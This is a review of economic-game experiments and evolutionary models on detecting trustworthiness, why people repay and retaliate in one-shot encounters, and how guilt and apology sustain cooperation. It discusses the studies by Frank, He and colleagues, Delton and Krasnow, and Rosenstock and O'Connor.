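The results of the six experiments varied more than chance would explain. In a 2002 study by Jeannette Brosig, 143 people had ten-minute conversations in pairs, and the ratio was 2.58. Sparks and colleagues' own three experiments gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The one that showed no accuracy had the largest groups, of three or four people. The one that showed the most accuracy let players learn each other's choices afterwards, so they had reputations to consider. Sparks and colleagues also left out players who said openly that they would defect, and who therefore weren't mimics. Their partners believed them in every known case, so including them would raise the accuracy.

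People do worse when they don't know that a game is coming. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before surprising them with a prisoner's dilemma. Students cooperated 66% of the time. When they guessed how each partner had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance. They would have been right 136 times if they had always predicted cooperation. In 87% of cases, students expected a partner to do whatever they had just done to that partner, so they seem to have relied on their own choices more than on anything they had noticed. In one analysis, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored high on a measure of callousness and manipulation.

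The contrast could mean that people observe each other more carefully when money is at stake, or that conversations before an announced game reveal people's plans for that game but little about their character.

### What promises reveal

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) separated the effect of meeting someone from the effect of hearing a promise. They analysed the choices of 276 people in Amsterdam who played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player got 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing. Some pairs chose before they met, some met for ten silent seconds first, and others talked for two minutes first. Half of the talking groups could say anything, while the rest could not say anything about their choice that might turn out to be a lie.

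Players estimated the probability that their partner would cooperate. The last column of the table shows how much higher the average estimate was for partners who cooperated than for those who defected.

| Contact before choosing | Players who cooperated | Difference in average estimates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6 |
| Ten seconds in silence | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% | 16 |
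| Two minutes of talk with promises allowed | 77% | 37 |

The differences of 6 and 2 points could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the 16-point difference is fairly weak. Players learned almost nothing from looking at someone, a little from a conversation without promises, and much more from a conversation with promises.

Of the 74 people who could make promises, 61 did, and 54 of those cooperated. Of the 13 who made no promise, only 3 cooperated. Someone who believed every promise and distrusted everyone else would have judged 64 of the 74 people correctly, or 86%. But 7 of the 17 defectors had promised to cooperate. If trustees in the trust game lied at the same rate and trustors believed every promise, selfish trustees would average about 2.5 euros and honest ones about 1.9. A sign can be a good guide overall and still leave mimics better off than honest people, because a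 successful lie earns so much.

He and colleagues also found that people who could make promises cooperated more than equally optimistic people who could not. They attribute about a quarter of the overall rise in cooperation to this effect, as one would expect if breaking a promise feels bad. They attribute the rest to "type recognition", but that share includes any increase in players' confidence in their partners, even if that confidence is unjustified.

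Promises may reveal honesty more than they create it. In a trust game by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, described by He and colleagues, people tended to keep their promises even when they knew that the message never reached the other player. People who exchanged irrelevant messages were about equally trustworthy. This fits Frank's view that some people are disposed to be honest, but it implies that others learn of this disposition largely from words, which are easy to fake.

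### Faces, smiles and gestures

Frank emphasised signs that people can't easily control, such as facial expressions and posture. Some of these might be visible in a photograph. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, showed 56 students photographs of 31 people who had played a trust game as trustees. For each face, the students chose whether to keep 10 Swiss francs or send them to the trustee, who would receive 30. The trustees had returned an average of only 6.78 francs, so sending the money usually left the student worse off.

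The students sent money 54% of the time, more often to people who looked trustworthy to them. Over 31 rounds they earned an average of 257 francs, when they would have earned 260 by trusting at random and 310 by never trusting anyone. Another 75 students saw the same faces altered by software to look more or less trustworthy, and they sent money more often to the more trustworthy-looking versions. In a second experiment, 266 people were paid more for guessing trustees' behaviour correctly, but they did no better than chance, whether or not the photographs included hair and other details. These faces influenced people's decisions but contained no useful information about honesty.

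Other studies of photographs have reported accuracy of around 55%. In one of them, Jan Verplaetse, Sven Vanneste and Johan Braeckman found in 2007 that observers did better than chance with photographs of players taken as they made their actual decision, but not with neutral portraits. If the informative sign is a passing expression, a potential partner would have to be watching at the right moment, and by then it may be too late to choose someone else.

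Accuracy can also be misleading if it comes from knowing how people usually behave. In 2013, Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt asked people to look at photographs of men and guess how the men had responded to another player's move. The guesses were better than chance because people assumed that the men had reciprocated, and most had. Seeing the photographs did not make the guesses more accurate. Knowing how people usually behave doesn't help a trustor distinguish an honest trustee from a mimic.

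Foo, Sutherland and colleagues found in two meta-analyses (*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*) that people judge trustworthiness from faces slightly more accurately than chance. *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, a review of economic games, concludes that people can detect cooperators to a small extent after meeting them or watching them on video, but have more difficulty when they see only pictures.

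Researchers have had trouble identifying which movements reveal that someone is untrustworthy. In 2012, David DeSteno and colleagues found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and face while talking to a stranger later gave that stranger less money. When a humanoid robot made the same movements, people expected it to be less generous. Manson and colleagues counted these movements in their own recordings and found no connection with defection or with what partners expected.

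Smiles have done somewhat better. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment that recorded people discussing what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. On Frank's theory, this should be true mainly of genuine smiles, which involve a muscle around the eye that most people find hard to control. But smiles without that muscle also predicted cooperation, so the smile's reliability in this experiment didn't depend on its being hard to fake. Perhaps few defectors try to get a better payoff by smiling, or perhaps they find it awkward to smile while planning to cheat.

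### Recognising who will get angry

Anger raises a different problem, because a person who will be furious about a low offer may look calm until it arrives. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game. Proposers could offer 2 or 5 of their 9 euros. Everyone offered 5 euros accepted, and 20 of the 69 offered 2 euros refused. In Amsterdam, 304 observers then saw pairs of responders, one who had accepted 2 euros and one who had rejected it, and tried to identify the rejecter.

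Observers who saw photographs were right almost 55% of the time. Those who saw videos were right 51.7% of the time, which could be due to chance. Both groups did better with the quarter of rejecters who looked angriest on receiving the low offer, and were right about them roughly 60% of the time.

This supports Frank's idea that tempers show in advance, but proposers would have to judge them more accurately before it changed their offers. A proposer who cares only about money should offer 5 euros and keep 4, instead of offering 2 and keeping 7, if the chance that an offer of 2 will be rejected is above 43%. About 29% of responders would reject an offer of 2. If a proposer judges responders with 60% accuracy, someone who looks like a rejecter has a 38% chance of being one, so the proposer should still offer 2. Accuracy would have to reach about 65% to justify offering 5. Even 60% is probably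 too high an estimate, because judging one person is harder than choosing between two.

The best clue van Leeuwen and colleagues found was facial asymmetry. Always choosing the person with the less symmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, and observers gave this clue too little weight. Since the study had only 20 rejecters, the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Facial asymmetry also isn't the kind of sign Frank described, because it is not an expression of anger.

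People do respond when someone looks angry. In 2014, Reed, DeScioli and Steven Pinker ran an online ultimatum game for one dollar. Before making an offer, proposers saw a written demand and a short video of the responder, played by an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger makes a doubtful threat more credible, and that a demand for half is believable without it. If proposers had simply wanted to appease an angry person, they should have offered more in both cases.

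The experiment shows that anger persuades people, but not whether it reliably predicts that someone will reject an offer. As van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the actress never had to make that decision. Her success even suggests that a trained person can get the benefits of a temper by faking it.

There is some evidence that poorly faked anger backfires. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben van Kleef reported in 2013 that negotiators made higher demands of someone who faked an angry expression than of someone who stayed neutral, because they trusted the faker less. They made lower demands when the other person worked up real anger before showing it. People may therefore be able to tell when an angry expression has no feeling behind it. Someone who can summon real anger at will is harder to judge, because observers can't tell whether the anger will last long enough for that person to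 walk away from the deal.

### Reputation in place of expression

If expressions reveal so little, people might instead learn about each other's emotions from past behaviour. Reputation can support trust, but it may do so without any emotion. Suppose a trustee has 20 dealings in the trust game, and each trustor knows what happened in the earlier ones. An honest trustee returns 4 euros each time and earns 40 in total. A calculating one does the same 19 times, then keeps everything in the last dealing, and earns 44. But 19 of the 20 trustors still do as well as they would have with an honest trustee, without needing to know what the trustee feels.

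A calculating person can also build a reputation for revenge, and loses as much by retaliating as someone who is really angry, so other people have the same reason to be careful with both. This fits the deterrence account well, since the avenger's protection comes from a record of revenge. The commitment account also requires that the record reveal how someone will act when revenge can no longer improve their reputation.

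A person's record can show that they are trustworthy only if it includes acts that a calculating person would have avoided. Helping without first finding out what it will involve may be such an act. Suppose the helper usually loses 1 unit by doing a favour, but one time in five loses 10. A calculating person checks first and helps only when the loss is 1, so they lose 0.8 on average. Someone who agrees without checking loses 2.8 on average. If looking trustworthy is worth less than the extra 2, only people who would have helped whatever the loss agree without checking.

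Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested this idea in 2016. Participants could check how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help, or help without looking. They were more likely to help without looking when another participant would learn how they had decided. Those who did so were trusted more in a later trust game and also returned more money, so helping without looking was an accurate sign of trustworthiness. Frank's theory predicts that people will admire unhesitating help, but some participants apparently chose not to look because it would impress others.

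Punishing on someone else's behalf can also signal trustworthiness. In another 2016 study, Jordan, Hoffman, Paul Bloom and Rand let participants pay to punish a player who had refused to share with someone else. Other participants then entrusted more money to punishers than to people who hadn't punished, and punishers returned more. When participants could also help the victim directly, they punished less often, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness. Being trusted more gives individuals a reason to punish offences that didn't harm them, even if the group doesn't benefit. This also fits Pedersen and colleagues' finding that witnesses to a theft hardly punished the thief when nobody else would see what they did.

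## Why people repay and retaliate in one-time anonymous encounters

Many people return money to an anonymous stranger in a one-shot game, even though they gain neither a reputation nor a future partner by doing so. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin's 2011 meta-analysis covered 162 versions of the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. On average, senders gave about half their money and recipients returned about 37% of what they received. Since experimenters usually tripled the money sent, senders got back slightly more than they had given.

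Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues calculated in 2004 that proposers in ultimatum games offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate would have been higher if more offers had been low. In the Tilburg experiment described above, 29% of responders refused 2 euros out of 9.

People behave similarly outside the laboratory. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip a waiter in a country they never plan to visit again.

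Trustees return money partly out of generosity and partly because they were trusted. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) describes a 2004 experiment by James Cox in which some trustees received money that a trustor had chosen to send, while others received similar sums that the trustor had no say in. Both groups gave some of the money to the trustor, but trustees gave more when the trustor had chosen to send it, even though repaying brought them no benefit.

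### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

People can rarely be certain that they won't meet someone again. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, imagine a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger. At a job interview the next day, the traveller discovers that the stranger is the head of the department. You can lose far more by offending a future colleague than by sharing a taxi with someone you never see again.

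Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that natural selection favoured people who risk cooperating with someone they will never meet again, because that mistake loses them less than defecting on a potential long-term partner. Suppose Ann plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 against someone who plays tit for tat. She thinks there is a 10% chance that this will start a relationship lasting ten rounds on average, and a 90% chance that they will never meet again. If she defects at the first meeting, she defects at every later one too, as defectors do in the paper's model, so both get nothing after the first round.

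| | The relationship lasts (10%) | They never meet again (90%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 20 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Ann defects | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ann should cooperate even though she is 90% sure that she will never see her partner again, because defecting is better only if the chance of a lasting relationship is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6%.

Delton and colleagues tested the idea by simulating populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Some pairs played once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, and used it with the true frequency of one-shot games to judge as accurately as possible whether its game was one-shot. At the start, agents defected whenever they believed it was, but their probability of cooperating despite that belief could evolve.

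With b = 3, c = 1, half the games one-shot and a moderately informative number, agents who believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96% when repeated games averaged ten. With a more informative number, the belief was wrong 7% of the time, and agents still cooperated in 47% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

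In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a game was repeated could evolve. They evolved to need so little evidence that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Cooperation also evolved when agents sometimes defected by accident and their partners never forgave them, though much less of it evolved when 90% of games were one-shot.

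The same reasoning applies to repayment, but repayment requires a higher chance of meeting again. Suppose a trustee has received 6 euros from an investor and can return 4 or nothing. If the relationship would last ten rounds on average, returning 4 each time earns the trustee 20, while keeping everything earns 6 and ends the relationship. If the two never meet again, returning 4 earns the trustee 2 and keeping everything earns 6. Repaying therefore earns more on average only if the chance of a lasting relationship exceeds 22%.

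Rejecting a low offer could also be a sensible bet that the relationship will last. A responder who refuses 1 euro loses that euro. But if a lasting relationship would bring nine more offers on average, and refusing raises each of them from 1 euro to 2, the responder gains 9 euros. Refusing is then worthwhile if the chance of such a relationship is above 11%. However, Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that repetition gives people less reason to insist on equal splits than to cooperate. If two people take turns as proposer, each can do almost as well by taking everything on their own turn as by getting half every time.

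### Waiting to find out

Ann could also defect at the first meeting and start cooperating if there is a second. The biologists Luke McNally and Colby Tanner raised this objection in 2011. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise it too, citing a more general model from Jagau and van Veelen's *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017). In that model, natural selection can favour people whose first impulse is to defect but who cooperate when they stop to think and realise the relationship has a future. An earlier model by Adam Bear and David Rand had ruled such people out, but only because of an assumption about how the effort of stopping to think varies.

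Ann's calculation changes if she can wait until a second meeting to cooperate. Against a tit-for-tat partner, she gets 3 by defecting at the first meeting. If they meet again, she cooperates while her partner retaliates, and both cooperate after that. A lasting relationship is worth 18.3 to her this way, instead of 20. With a 10% chance of such a relationship, waiting earns her 4.53 on average, compared with 3.8 for cooperating at once. Cooperating at the first meeting is best only if the chance is above 37%.

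If everyone else waits too, Ann should wait even when she is certain the relationship will last. She would lose 1 by cooperating first, and her partner would cooperate from the second meeting anyway. Two people who both wait get 18 from a lasting relationship, so they give up little by being cautious.

The error argument therefore depends on how partners respond to an initial defection. If they never forgive it, Ann has to cooperate from the start or lose the chance to cooperate with them later. In the simulation, anyone who defected in the first round kept defecting forever, so agents had no way to make up for a bad start.

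In their *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accept that the advantage of cooperating first would be smaller if defectors could change course, but say that selection would still favour it. They add that hesitant strategies can't explain why people are often generous on the first move. This generosity is a good reason not to use such strategies to describe people, but it doesn't explain why natural selection didn't produce them.

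Matthew Zefferman found in 2014 that one-shot cooperation did not evolve in simulations with certain mixtures of strategies. Delton and Krasnow reply that in those simulations the best first move was to defect even in a relationship that was certain to last, so individuals lost nothing by mistaking such a relationship for a one-shot encounter. They say their own model predicts the same result. This narrows their argument to the claim that generosity towards strangers evolves as a by-product only where a bad first impression does lasting damage.

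The objection is weaker for repayment. A trustee who keeps the money to see whether the trustor comes back has already betrayed the trustor, who then has little reason to risk 3 euros again. The error argument may therefore be a better explanation of why people honour trust than of why they cooperate first.

### How much do people respond to the future?

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, challenge the argument in two ways. "Error management" is the theory that natural selection favors making frequent minor errors to avoid rare serious ones. They call reciprocity "unbiased" because Ann can cooperate at a 10% chance of a lasting relationship without the evolved bias that writers often use to explain generosity towards strangers. She only has to know the chance and prefer a higher expected payoff.

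The advantage of cooperating is initially fragile in Delton and colleagues' five-round example. Cooperating despite believing that an encounter is one-shot is advantageous if the chance that the belief is wrong, multiplied by the chance that a long-term partner cooperates, is above 12.5%. At the start of the simulation, these chances are about 16% and 84%, so their product is just over 13%. If a tenth of the partners who would have cooperated defected instead, the product would fall to about 12%, and cooperation would no longer be advantageous. The margin widens as more agents cooperate despite believing that the encounter is one-shot.

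If people are generous only as a bet on meeting again, they should stop when an experimenter convinces them that they won't. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that people do understand such information. In experiments that Pedro Dal Bó reported in 2005, and that he and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed in 2018, people distinguished quite accurately between games that were likely to continue and games that were not. It would be odd if they couldn't also distinguish a low chance of another round from no chance.

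But people don't adjust perfectly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Their best choice therefore didn't depend on predicting another person's behaviour or caring about that person. Only 1–3% always chose as a payoff-maximising player would, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. People can respond to the future on average while individuals still make many mistakes.

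Delton and colleagues answer that people may sincerely say a game is one-shot while acting on an unconscious judgment that they could meet the other player again. They cite a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which people were less generous when the procedure visibly guaranteed anonymity than when the experimenter only promised it. This suggests that some apparent one-shot generosity reflects doubt about the experimenter's assurances. However, the theory would be untestable if researchers could explain away any contrary result by saying that the unconscious judgment had ignored the evidence of anonymity. They need to specify which signs of a future meeting affect that judgment.

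An evolved, specialised bias would be difficult to detect in any case, because a general ability to weigh risks could produce the same choices. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found with a model and an experiment that people make more minor errors to avoid serious ones when present incentives encourage it.

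### Refusing money in private

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) studied an "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps their own share. Between 30% and 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer never learned of the rejection.

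Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that dislike of inequality can't explain this, because rejecting the offer makes the outcome more unequal. Deterrence and the wish to send a message can't directly explain the private version either. People in Crockett and colleagues' experiments on hidden punishment at least made the offender poorer, whereas Yamagishi's responders harmed only themselves.

Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger works as a commitment device because it makes people act without regard to the immediate consequences. If responders considered each time whether rejecting an offer was useful, a proposer could count on them to accept. The results of Yamagishi and colleagues fit this view to some extent.

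But a commitment to reject offers is only valuable when rejection affects the proposer. In the impunity game, a selfish proposer keeps the same amount whether or not the responder refuses, so expecting a refusal gives them no reason to offer more. Even on the commitment account, private rejection is therefore a misfire of an emotion that evolved for situations in which refusal affects the proposer.

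Refusals that leave the proposer unharmed could equally come from anger that evolved for repeated dealings, in which walking away from a bad bargain usually hurt the other person too. But only about half as many people refuse unfair offers when refusal doesn't harm the proposer as when it does, so many responders do take the consequences into account.

Some responders may also refuse unfair offers because accepting would feel humiliating, or because they want to see themselves as people who don't put up with such treatment. That wish might help them act consistently when others are watching, and so build a reputation. Researchers could distinguish this from commitment in Frank's sense by letting proposers meet responders before an ordinary ultimatum game, and separately recording which responders reject unfair offers in private. If private rejecters get better offers from people who have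 only just met them, their anger is visible to others, as Frank's theory requires. Reputation is the better explanation if only people who know their record offer them more.

### Are people just confused?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West proposed a simpler explanation in 2013, at least for public goods games: people may contribute because they misunderstand how to make money. Participants in their experiments contributed similar amounts even when the researchers hadn't told them that contributing benefited anyone else. In a 2016 study with Claire El Mouden, they found that people also matched the contributions of computers, whose welfare they presumably didn't care about, and that those who understood the game less well contributed more.

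According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, the economist Colin Camerer replied in 2013 that the first study's methods were flawed and that confusion was inconsistent with many other findings. They also cite a simpler test, a 2002 study by James Andreoni and John Miller in which people just chose between amounts of money for themselves and for someone else. There was no game to misunderstand, and a sizeable share still gave up money for the other person.

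Confusion better explains contributions to a common pot than repayment or retaliation. In a public goods game, players have to work out that each unit they contribute returns less than a unit to them. A trustee who has 6 euros only has to see that returning 4 leaves 2, and a responder who rejects 2 euros knows they will get nothing. Some players may misunderstand even this, but their confusion would also have to make them repay more when the trustor chose to trust them than when the trustor had no choice.

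Evolutionary theorists have suggested another way that mistakes could explain generous offers. Responders who reject a tiny offer lose very little, so selection only slowly removes the tendency to reject such offers. David Rand and colleagues showed in 2013 that new mutations could keep enough of these responders in the population to make generous offers worthwhile. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that raising offers to the levels seen in experiments would require unreasonably high mutation rates unless selection were very weak. If the mistakes are failures to learn which behaviour earns more, the explanation conflicts with responders knowing exactly what they are giving up.

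### Repetition and group competition together

The error argument depends on the assumption that reciprocity evolved in repeated relationships, an assumption Delton and Krasnow state openly. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues question it in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024). In their model, two people take turns giving each other any part of what they have, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. A strategy specifies an opening transfer and a response to each possible transfer by the partner.

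When people can give partial amounts, they can practice ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving more than a stingy partner did but less than a generous one did. For example, an ambiguous reciprocator might give 2 units in response to 0 and 8 in response to 10. Ambiguous reciprocators undermine cooperation even though they never become common for long.

Suppose everyone has 10 units at each meeting and gives all of them, and gifts double in value when received. Some people would give 0.4 less for every unit a partner held back, and others 0.6 less. While everybody gives 10, both groups behave identically, so selection barely favors either and chance can make either response common. A newcomer who gives only 9 saves 1. If partners respond by giving 0.4 less, the newcomer receives 0.8 less and comes out ahead. If they give 0.6 less, the newcomer receives 1.2 less and comes out behind. Chance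 can therefore leave a population open to people who give slightly less than they get. In the simulations, ambiguous strategies invaded and then gave way to strategies that reduce transfers further at each step, until little cooperation remained. Increasing the number of meetings from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

Competition between groups didn't reliably support cooperation by itself either. It worked only if few people moved between groups, small differences in wealth strongly affected which group won, and people didn't move after cooperating but before the groups competed. Migrants who left during that interval took the benefits of cooperation with them.

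Repeated interaction and competition between groups together often produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition made generous reciprocity advantageous, and competition removed groups where it had begun to decline. The combination worked even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. It didn't always succeed, but it depended less on particular assumptions than either mechanism alone.

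Efferson and colleagues compared these results with a one-shot experiment among the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. According to the University of Zurich, each participant got five units of local currency. Of the 73 people who moved first, 36 had a partner from their own group and 37 from the other. Another 70 decided how they would respond to each possible transfer.

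People who moved first gave more to members of their own group. Those who responded tended to return more than they had received to members of their own group, and less to outsiders. The same pattern often evolved in the model when it combined repetition with group competition. With only one of these, the model mostly produced stinginess towards everyone.

The experiment supports the combined model less strongly than this match suggests. If repeated dealings can sustain cooperation after all, the error argument also predicts generosity towards members of one's own group, since people are more likely to meet them again. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that the usual versions of the two theories make overlapping predictions. Their case against repetition alone therefore depends mainly on the simulations. Participants could also have learned from experience whom to trust. The model covers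 only giving, so it doesn't explain why someone would reject money to punish a stranger.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict that repayment in a one-shot trust game will depend on different things.

| Explanation | Repayment should depend mainly on | It should depend less on |
|---|---|---|
| Error argument | Signs that the two people may meet again | Shared group membership, if those signs are the same |
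| Commitment account | Whether the trustor chose to trust the trustee | The chance of meeting again |
| Repetition combined with group competition | Whether both belong to the same group | An individual's chance of meeting the trustor again |
| Confusion | How well the trustee understands the game | Whether the trustor is a person or a computer |

In ordinary life, people are more likely to meet members of their own group again, so researchers would have to separate group membership from the chance of meeting again. They could pair trustees with a member of their own group about to emigrate and with an outsider about to move in next door. The error argument would be favoured if trustees returned more to the future neighbour, and the combined model if they returned more to the departing group member. Equal repayment to both would fit the commitment account, but only if people who had met the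 trustees beforehand could tell which trustees would repay.

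## Do guilt and gratitude lead people to repair and repay?

A trustee who returns 4 of 6 euros still gains, but guilt can leave people much worse off. They confess to things nobody would have found out, pay back more than they took, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves. Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, point out that confession puts people at the mercy of others, and that guilty people often suffer and avoid company. The expectation of guilt is easier to explain than guilt after an offence, because it stops people from committing offences that would lose them a partner.

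In the exchange account, guilt after a wrong saves the relationship. Contrite tit-for-tat players save it just by accepting retaliation, because both sides agree on who was at fault. But real victims also have to decide whether an apology is sincere.

### When an apology is worth believing

*Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) uses an example to show why an apology alone may not be convincing. Bob works in Allison's cupcake factory for one cupcake a day, and he steals an extra one. If he just says sorry, Allison learns nothing, because a man who planned to steal again would say the same. If he offers to clean the whole factory, she learns more, because that much work is worth doing for a lifetime of daily cupcakes but not for the chance to steal one more.

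Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) turn this idea into a model in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the main simulations, each round has a 95% chance of leading to another, so a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average, and players accidentally make the wrong move 1% of the time. The model includes five strategies.

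| Strategy | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for good |
| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologises after defecting and forgives partners who apologise |
| Faker | Always defects and apologises each time |

Apologising lowers a player's payoff, and a faker's apology doesn't always convince the partner.

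A simplified calculation without accidents shows how these two features protect guilt-prone players. Two guilt-prone players get 2 each in every round. A faker whose apologies always work gets 3, minus the cost of an apology, so faking is better than honesty unless an apology costs more than 1. Now suppose that apologies are free but that a guilt-prone player who detects a fake one never trusts that partner again. The faker gets 1 more per round than an honest partner would until a fake apology is detected, and 1 less per round after that. Since 19 more rounds follow on average, faking is worse than honesty if victims detect more than 1 in 19 fake apologies. In relationships that last five rounds on average, they would have to detect more than 1 in 4.

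This is much less demanding than the one-off trust game, where guilt could spread only if people judged each other with more than 75% accuracy. Fakers have to deceive the same person repeatedly, while honest players seldom need to apologise. With an error rate of 1%, two guilt-prone players make about four accidental defections between them in ten relationships of 20 rounds, so even a victim who wrongly rejected many sincere apologies would rarely lose a good partner. This tolerance for mistakes matters because guilt, unlike fear or anger, has no distinctive facial expression.

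Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of conditions, leaving out the grim trigger strategy. When the simulations stopped, every population was heading towards universal guilt-proneness or universal defection. When 95% of fake apologies worked, guilt evolved most often if apologising reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When 90% worked, it evolved most often with a reduction of 0.2. When fewer than 90% worked, any reduction made guilt less likely to evolve, because it harmed guilt-prone players and did little to set them apart from fakers. Guilt was more likely to evolve if fakers lost more by apologising than sincere apologisers did, as they would if victims demanded more from people who seemed insincere.

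Rosenstock and O'Connor's model therefore explains apologies that involve pain and sacrifice only where remorse is easy to fake. They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain how guilt-prone players came to both apologise and forgive. Someone who apologised in a population that never forgave would make the sacrifice and gain nothing.

### Guilt and the other person's remorse

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, model whether people should feel guilty towards someone who has treated them just as badly and isn't sorry, partly in the hope of designing machines that behave ethically. Players in the model don't make mistakes. Those who can feel guilt defect deliberately in the first round, and their guilt then lowers their payoff. "Non-social" guilt depends only on what the player did. "Social" guilt arises only if the partner feels guilty too, and finding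 that out takes effort. Players with either kind of guilt may switch to cooperation, or they may feel guilty and keep defecting. The model also includes cooperators and defectors who never feel guilt, for a total of six strategies.

The table shows a player's total payoff over ten rounds of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, when guilt subtracts 1 and checking on a partner's feelings subtracts 0.1 each time. The guilt-prone players in the table are those who switch to cooperation.

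| | Partner with social guilt | Partner with non-social guilt | Partner who defects without guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player with social guilt | 7.9 | 7.9 | −1 |
| Player with non-social guilt | 8 | 8 | −10 |
| Player who defects without guilt | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Non-social guilt does slightly better than social guilt as long as everyone feels one or the other, because it saves the effort of checking. But it does very badly against a defector, who gets nine rounds of unreturned cooperation. In a mixed population, where everyone deals with everyone else, non-social guilt therefore never stays common for long. It replaces social guilt, defectors replace it, and social guilt then replaces the defectors, which starts the cycle again.

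Social guilt did best in mixed populations when checking took little effort and guilt reduced a player's payoff by about as much as cooperating did. If guilt hurts less, a player does better to put up with it and keep defecting. If it hurts much more, guilt-prone players lose too much in the first round. The model thus gives a reason to expect guilt to be moderately painful.

The results change when players deal only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 players on a grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 players in networks where a few people had many connections. Guilt-prone players formed clusters and mostly met each other, which protected them from defectors. Social guilt then survived over a much wider range of payoff deductions. Non-social guilt survived on the grid under some conditions, and it became abundant in the uneven networks when b was 4.

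People tend to feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders. This is what we would expect if guilt had evolved in clusters, but the exchange account also predicts it, because group members are more likely to be future partners. The model doesn't include anyone who displays remorse without feeling it, so it is less informative than Rosenstock and O'Connor's about how guilt persists when some people fake it.

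### Does guilt change what people do?

Both models assume that guilt leads to better behaviour. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au tested this in 2003 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary by Cimpeanu and colleagues, making people feel guilty increased cooperation among those who had been uncooperative. In a second experiment, with ultimatum games, people who felt guilty about a selfish offer tended to be more generous a week later. The first result is better evidence that guilt caused the change, since people who feel guilty unprompted may be more considerate anyway.

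Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020), in *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt*, studied guilt between people who had just worked together. Pairs of friends or strangers used a two-person device to carry a marble across a table, and dropped it about ten times on average. The experimenters then privately told one player that his or her poor coordination had reduced the pair's reward from £20 to £15, and asked that player to divide 15 coins with the partner. These players gave their partners nine coins on average. The guiltier they felt, the more they gave, whether or not the partner was a close friend and whether or not they thought the partner blamed them.

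That fits the idea that guilt motivates repair. The exchange account also predicts more guilt and more repair towards a valuable friend, but there was no sign of more repair. The experiment had no comparison group of players without a reason to feel guilty, so it can't show how much of the generosity came from guilt.

To the other player, it appeared that the partner had silently taken ten coins and left five. This player watched a video of the partner, filmed either before the game or while the partner heard the bad news, and could change the division. Players took back about two coins on average. Close friends took back more if they thought the partner looked guilty, which seems to contradict the idea that showing guilt wins forgiveness. However, the effect disappeared when Julle-Danière and colleagues removed ten extreme values, so it may not be real. If it is real, the apology models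 could explain it, because a partner who looks guilty but has still kept two thirds of the money has admitted the offence without giving anything up to make amends.

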